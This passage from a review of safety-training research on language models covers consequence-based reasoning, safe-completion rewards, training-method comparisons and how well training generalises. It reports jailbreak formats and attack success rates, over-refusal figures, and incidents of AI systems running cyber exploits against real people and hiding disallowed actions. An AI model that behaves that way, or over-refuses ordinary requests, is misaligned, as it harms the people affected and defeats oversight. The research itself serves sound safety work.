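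The advantage of consequences over general safety reasoning is less certain. It is about five or six points of harm gap, on roughly 150 requests of each type, and could be chance. It could also come from better examples, since according to the paper, a much larger model wrote the reasoning about consequences.

Results on other tests were mixed. On harmful requests rewritten to be persuasive, the attack success rate (ASR) for Mistral was 92.8% originally, 31.2% after training on replies alone and 23.0% after training on consequences. For Qwen, the two kinds of training gave similar rates, 37.3% and 35.3%. On an attack that adds special tokens before the request, training on replies alone worked better for both models. After training on consequences, the share of harmless XSTest requests answered rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for Qwen and fell from 70.7% to 67.9% for Mistral. Over-refusal hardly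 rose on these plainer requests, although it had risen steeply on the mismatched ones.

The researchers also tested whether a request's real risk could be read from Qwen's internal activity. They trained a probe on requests whose apparent and real risks agreed, then tested it on requests where they differed. The probe was almost perfectly accurate in the middle layers but less accurate in later ones. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent harm without refusing. However, the four requests in each group share a topic, so some of the accuracy may come from vocabulary the probe had already seen.

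### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed both the rule and the reward for GPT-5. The test in the new policy on wrongdoing is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but no usable detail. Yuan and colleagues call these replies safe completions.

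The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how safe a reply is (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative. Suppose someone sends the bakery's assistant a blank card for the secret lemon cake recipe:

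| Reply | s | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed card | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The ingredients without the quantities | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| A bare apology | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A polite refusal with a shortbread recipe | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A completed card gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare apology gets little, even though it is perfectly safe. The earlier reward for correct refusals required someone to decide whether the request called for a refusal, and the request's form could mislead them. Here the safety score depends on what the reply reveals. The recipe is equally secret whether the customer sent a question or a card, so a reply that reveals it should get zero reward in both cases.

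The reward makes the right behavior depend less on a request's form, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave correctly when the form was not in its training. The reward models that produce the scores see the prompt as well as the reply, and may also respond to form, as other judges do. Short outputs are especially difficult to score. The letter B is harmless text unless the reward model considers the question, and an ordinary-looking tool call may be one step of a harmful plan.

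### Results of safe-completion training

To isolate the effect of the new method, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. It tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, sorted into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the user's intent is unclear). Safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

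GPT-5's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two products differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method. In that pair, human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

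GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The study didn't measure whether GPT-5's failures are also milder when a request gets past its safety training because of an unusual form.

None of these tests varies form systematically. GPT-5 declined the wording that o3 had fully answered, offering general safety guidance instead, but the paper doesn't show GPT-5's reply to the other wording. On Chen, Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 did well on one set and badly on another, so training on safe outputs evidently hasn't made it reliable in that format.

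Some dependence on wording is also deliberate. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the policy requires a refusal even when the information is general enough to give to anyone else. Two requests can therefore get different replies even if answering them would enable the same things. Other researchers want to keep refusals but improve what the model says when it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers a model's internal activity to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

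### A comparison of three training methods

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared training with and without written reasons on three base models. One method was ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions and safety examples. Another added reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that justified each safety decision. The third, ORPO, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In the table, the first figure is the ASR on StrongREJECT and the second is over-refusal on XSTest. StrongREJECT presents harmful requests directly and in six other ways, including role-play, an encyclopedia article and simple letter codes.

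| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reasoning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Adding reasons reduced both kinds of error in all three models. Gemma's result was the most striking, with less than 1% over-refusal and an ASR about a quarter of that from ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was much smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 more varied attacks. There, adding reasons lowered Llama's ASR only from 47.8% to 45.3% and raised Qwen's slightly, while preference pairs lowered ASR to between 3.4% and 21.8% in all three models.

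The preference method used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so some of its advantage may come from the data. The researchers also measured over-refusal by searching for stock phrases, which may work less well on replies that begin with a chain of reasoning.

They then examined how each model produces its refusals and looked for three properties:

- Refusal doesn't depend on a few components.
- Steering the model towards safety doesn't damage its general ability.
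- Small, targeted changes can correct its safety behaviour.

No method had all three. Steering especially damaged Llama. At moderate strength, it cut the reasoning-trained version's score on 200 exam questions from 31.5% to 4.0%, and the other two versions scored zero. The same kind of steering hardly affected Gemma's scores, so the result depends on the model as well as the training.

The paper applies its criteria loosely in places. For example, it counts the preference-trained models' over-refusal as a failure of the second property, although it defines that property by what happens during steering. The properties also describe how easily engineers could repair a model, so a model could lack one of them and still judge requests by their content, or have all three and judge requests by their form.

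### How far the training carries over

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had behaved in unwanted ways, including carrying out cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's safety training evidently hasn't prevented all such behaviour, though these incidents don't show which training methods failed. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests couldn't rule out harmful actions in other situations and that they didn't fully understand why their best methods worked.

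Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for training on reasons and consequences, because a model could learn to write a good explanation while something else determines whether it refuses. Comparing the explanation with the model's internal activity would be one way to check.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten known failures, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents improved their methods by repeatedly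 testing them on public safety benchmarks, so a similar search for ways to reduce form effects would need a benchmark that presents both harmful and harmless requests in many forms.
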